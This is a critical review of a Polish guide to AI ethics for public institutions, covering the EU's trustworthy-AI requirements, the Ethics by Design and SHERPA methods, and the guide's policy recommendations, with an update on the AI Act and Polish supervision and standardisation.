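Chojnowski writes in the foreword that the guide is not about the AI Act or technical standards because the authors wanted to concentrate on ethics, and because copyright protects the text of standards, so they could have discussed them only superficially. The copyright reason does not apply to the AI Act, which anybody can read and quote. He gives a better reason for treating ethics separately in one of his chapters, where he says that organisations that aim for purely formal compliance with the act may lose sight of the purpose of trustworthy AI. Companies still have to deal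 with both ethics and the act. Chojnowski says that many of the act's requirements coincide with the guidelines, but he does not say which ones.

### From fundamental rights to seven requirements

In the opening chapter, Sroka argues that "AI ethics" really means the ethics of people towards AI, because people still decide how algorithms operate. He thinks the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already sets out the values Europeans want to live by, and that they now have to enforce them. He also claims, without economic evidence, that ethics limits nothing except suffering and that any apparent loss of growth is short-term. His account of the AI Act relies on the 2021 draft and stops at the negotiations of 2023, so it was out of date when the guide appeared.

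Kaszuba's chapter covers the relationship between law, ethics and governance. One of her examples is software that assesses job candidates by the emotions it detects in their recorded answers, before a recruiter watches the recordings. People from different cultures express emotions differently, so the software may misread some candidates.

Chojnowski's first chapter explains the European Commission's guidelines, which use fundamental rights to derive four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The principles lead to seven requirements.

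| Requirement | Principle behind it | What it asks for, in part |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Autonomy | Users can question a result, and people can intervene |
| Technical robustness and safety | Prevention of harm | Protection from attacks, a fallback plan, accurate and repeatable results |
| Privacy and data governance | Prevention of harm | Good data, with rules on which staff may see personal data |
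| Transparency | Explicability | Records of data and decisions, explanations suited to the audience, and notice that a system is AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Early removal of bias, accessible design, consultation with those affected |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Fairness and prevention of harm | Attention to energy use, social relations and democracy |
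| Accountability | Fairness | Audits, a way to report harm, and redress |

The principles can conflict. For example, predicting crimes may prevent harm, but the surveillance it requires reduces people's autonomy and privacy. Under the guidelines, developers should reason through such conflicts case by case and, if no ethically acceptable compromise exists, stop developing or using the system in that form.

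Chojnowski put his own criticisms of the guidelines mostly in footnotes. One is that robustness is supposed to be a separate component of trustworthy AI, yet the guidelines develop it only as a requirement derived from ethical principles. That is mostly untidiness, and his point about the crime example is more important. The principles read as limits on abuse, but the example treats preventing harm as a reason to deploy AI. The guidelines do not settle which reading is right. Under the second, a police force could cite an ethical principle in favour of a system, whereas under the first the principle could only limit the system's use.

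Chojnowski also reports that Paul Nemitz of the European Commission objected to the whole idea of trusting AI. At a CET conference in June 2022, Nemitz said that people need to stay critical of every form of power, including power exercised through technology. Chojnowski replied that readers should look past the word "trust" to the rights and requirements behind it. This is a reasonable defence of the guidelines, but Nemitz's worry is partly about how the word affects people who will never read them.

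### Mittelstadt's objection

Bogiel's chapter presents an argument by Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher of technology, who wrote in 2019 that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. Many AI codes resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thinks those principles work in medicine because of four things that AI lacks:

- **Shared aims.** Doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests above those of their institution. AI developers, their employers and users may want different things, and nobody clearly occupies the patient's position.
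- **Professional norms.** Medicine has refined its norms over centuries and restricts entry to the profession. AI developers come from many disciplines with different cultures.
- **Proven methods.** Hospitals have ethics committees and professional boards to help with difficult cases. Developers are still testing ways to turn principles into practice.
- **Accountability.** A doctor who breaks the rules can face sanctions. A programmer usually cannot lose the right to work as one.

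Bogiel accepts most of this but replies that principles are still an important step. She says organisations also need ways to put them into practice, and refers readers to Ethics by Design. Without these, she says, principles are of little use and may become a way to manipulate a company's image.

Her reply deals mainly with the lack of methods. A team can follow Ethics by Design carefully and still work for an employer whose interests conflict with those of the people its system affects. Karkliniewska's chapter helps a little. She recommends that programmers, ethicists, lawyers and managers assess risks together and that every level of management monitor the results, but these people all answer to the same organisation.

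In her chapter, Tyl discusses a 2021 study by Jacqui Ayling and Adriane Chapman, who found 169 frameworks related to AI ethics and analysed 39 of them. The tools fell into three groups: impact assessments, audits, and technical or design tools. None was based on specific legislation, so companies used them as voluntary self-regulation, without the outside checks that are normal in other fields. Most were for people who build AI systems or make decisions about them, and did little to involve anyone else. Tyl wants tools that fit the law more closely, and she expects the AI Act to help. In the closing chapter, Sroka proposes certificates for AI specialists in the public sector, the guide's nearest equivalent to a medical licence. He doesn't say whether specialists could lose their certificate.

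### Ethics by Design, level by level

Ethics by Design comes from SIENNA, an EU research project. Kowalska stresses that it gives ethical requirements the same weight as reliability and safety. It has five levels, from the most abstract to the most specific. Suppose a city is building software to pick out housing benefit applications for extra checks, and wants the software to be transparent.

1. **Values.** The city adopts transparency as a value, because officials cannot oversee a system if they have no idea how it works.
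2. **Requisites.** These are conditions the system has to meet. An official must be able to find out why the software picked out a particular application, and must know the software's purpose and limits.
3. **Guidelines.** These are tasks for the development team, spread over six stages from setting goals to testing. While specifying requirements, the team asks whether deep learning is suitable, since its decisions may be too hard to explain. It then designs a log of the system's decisions, and during testing it checks that officials realise an algorithm made the recommendation.
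4. **Methodologies.** The team fits these tasks into its usual way of working. If it builds software in short cycles, it repeats the relevant checks in each cycle.
5. **Tools and methods.** The team chooses particular techniques, such as explainable AI software that shows which details of an application counted most.

The method's strength is that it gives someone a definite task at a definite time. Kowalska points out that many ethical problems come from the data and the choice of model, which are hard to change later. She adds that people easily agree a system should be fair, but many projects failed because they had no way to turn that agreement into work.

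She also acknowledges that adapting the method to a project takes close cooperation between ethicists and the various technical teams. Many companies have no ethicist, so without further guidance the teams that need the most help will benefit least from the fifth level. She suggests writing at least general instructions on tools and processes for three common kinds of project, those that use images, text or tables of data.

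Explanations can also be misleading, a problem Chojnowski had discussed with Przemysław Biecek years earlier. Kowalska's testing tasks include checking that users understand the explanations, but not that the explanations are accurate. Her chapter also doesn't cite a trial comparing systems built with and without the method.

### Organisations that use AI without building it

Ethics by Design is of limited use to an office that buys finished software. Chojnowski's second chapter therefore covers guidelines from SHERPA, another EU project with largely the same leadership as SIENNA. He calls this approach "Ethically aligned Implementation", his own label.

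SHERPA's authors combined seven requirements, very close to the Commission's, with a model of how organisations run their IT. The board is responsible for overall strategy. Executives are responsible for five stages: planning, buying or designing a system, introducing it, operating it, and monitoring and improving it. The result is 72 specific requirements. The first nine are general, and the rest apply the seven broad requirements to one or more of the stages. (Chojnowski gives the number of the rest as 62, but requirements 10 to 72 make 63.)

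If the city bought its benefits software instead of building it, requirements 36 to 44 would cover transparency. Two of these concern keeping a record of how the system works, four concern explanations and three concern informing people. Chojnowski deliberately left out what the individual requirements say because he wanted to explain how the parts fit together. His chapter is a useful overview of the SHERPA document, which seems to need one because it uses the word "requirement" for three different things. But an official who wants to know what to do still has to read the original.

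He admits that matching requirements to stages of work will take users more effort with SHERPA than with Ethics by Design, but he thinks the effort may make them adapt the guidelines more thoughtfully. That might happen in an organisation that is already committed, but a busy office could just as easily give up or pay a consultant to fill in the forms.

### Recommendations to central government

Sroka wrote the recommendations, which ask the government to:

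- set up a Central Ethical Council for AI to advise national and local government and public institutions
- make ethics a condition of public aid, including grants, both when judging applications and while the projects are running
- fund research on AI ethics, including research centres and think tanks
- run a public campaign about ethical use of AI by the state

The main proposal is the council, which would write common standards, monitor AI systems, train officials, publish reports and investigate complaints. It would also list the most important institutions that use AI, such as the social insurance institution, the health fund, the police and the courts, and an independent panel would assess their systems. This is ambitious for a body that could only advise. Sroka doesn't say what would happen if the police rejected its advice, or how much the council would cost.

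Money for think tanks that work on ethical AI could benefit CET, where both Chojnowski and Sroka had roles. The guide lists both affiliations in its author notes, but not next to the recommendation.

There is no public evidence that the government has set up the council. It has taken some related steps, though nothing links them to the guide. A handbook on the government website gov.pl, from February 2026 or later, explains to public offices how to use AI tools safely and when to avoid them. This overlaps with Sroka's call for training, but advice on everyday tools is much less than an independent assessment of the systems that the police or courts use.

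The other recommendations would most obviously belong in the new national AI policy to 2030. The ministry received about 1,000 proposed changes to the policy in June 2025, according to a reply published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. In April 2026 it sent out a draft for another round of comments (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, 2026). It is unclear whether the government has since adopted the policy.

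In response to the draft, the non-governmental organisation Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska (2026) asked for a rule that citizens be told whenever an office has used AI, to any extent and at any stage, in preparing a case, letter, analysis or decision. It argued that AI can affect a case even if an official formally makes the decision. That is right, but "to any extent" would presumably include correcting punctuation, and a label on nearly every letter would give citizens very little information.

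There is no sign of action on grants, research funding or the public campaign. A ministry could have taken some of these steps without announcing them, for example by adding an ethics question to a grant form.

### The AI Act and Polish supervision since the guide

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on the riskiest practices took effect on 2 February 2025, two days after the ministry announced the guide. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until 2028. Any delay would make the guide more relevant, because organisations would have to rely more on voluntary guidelines until the duties apply.

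Poland also needs its own law to specify who supervises AI. The first draft received more than 2,000 comments from 110 organisations and individuals in late 2024. A revised draft from February 2025, *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2025), covers supervision of the market for AI systems and general-purpose models.

Under the plan, a new commission would handle supervision. Shortly before the government was due to discuss the bill, TVP Info reported that the Sejm would appoint the commission's chair with the Senate's consent. Its members would include the heads of the competition and telecommunications offices and representatives of the financial and broadcasting regulators. A Social Council on AI would advise the commission. This council is the closest thing to Sroka's ethical council, but it would advise a market regulator, whereas he wanted a body to examine the state's own use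 of AI. It is unconfirmed whether the bill has become law.

### Technical Committee 338

Chojnowski's other advisory role was on Technical Committee 338 on AI at the Polish Committee for Standardization (PKN). Under PKN's rules (PKN, 2019), its president appoints each technical committee to work on standards in one field. The proposal to create the AI committee appeared in Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Aktualności* in September 2023.

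The committee brings Polish experts into European and international work on standards, and tries to ensure the results suit Polish technology and business. According to Chojnowski's biography, its two main partners are the international committee SC 42 and its European counterpart, JTC 21. ISO describes SC 42 as the focus of AI standardisation and a source of guidance for other committees. Both committees' work can matter a great deal because the European Commission asks standards bodies to support its laws with technical detail.

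The action plan of PKN's AI committee, *Plan działania KT nr 338 ds. Sztucznej Inteligencji* (2024), covers security, privacy, transparency, resistance to errors and ways to test performance. It includes "responsible AI", meaning requirements that help reduce discrimination and bias, but places the ethical assessment of AI itself outside standardisation. A standard might specify how to measure whether the city's benefits software makes more mistakes about one group than another, but it would not cover whether the city should use such software at all, which is the kind of question Chojnowski wanted students to ask.

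His own contribution to the committee is undocumented. The January 2025 biography is the latest evidence that he belonged to it or to GRAI. The OECD still listed GRAI as active in December 2025, but it is unconfirmed whether he was serving in either body a year after that biography.
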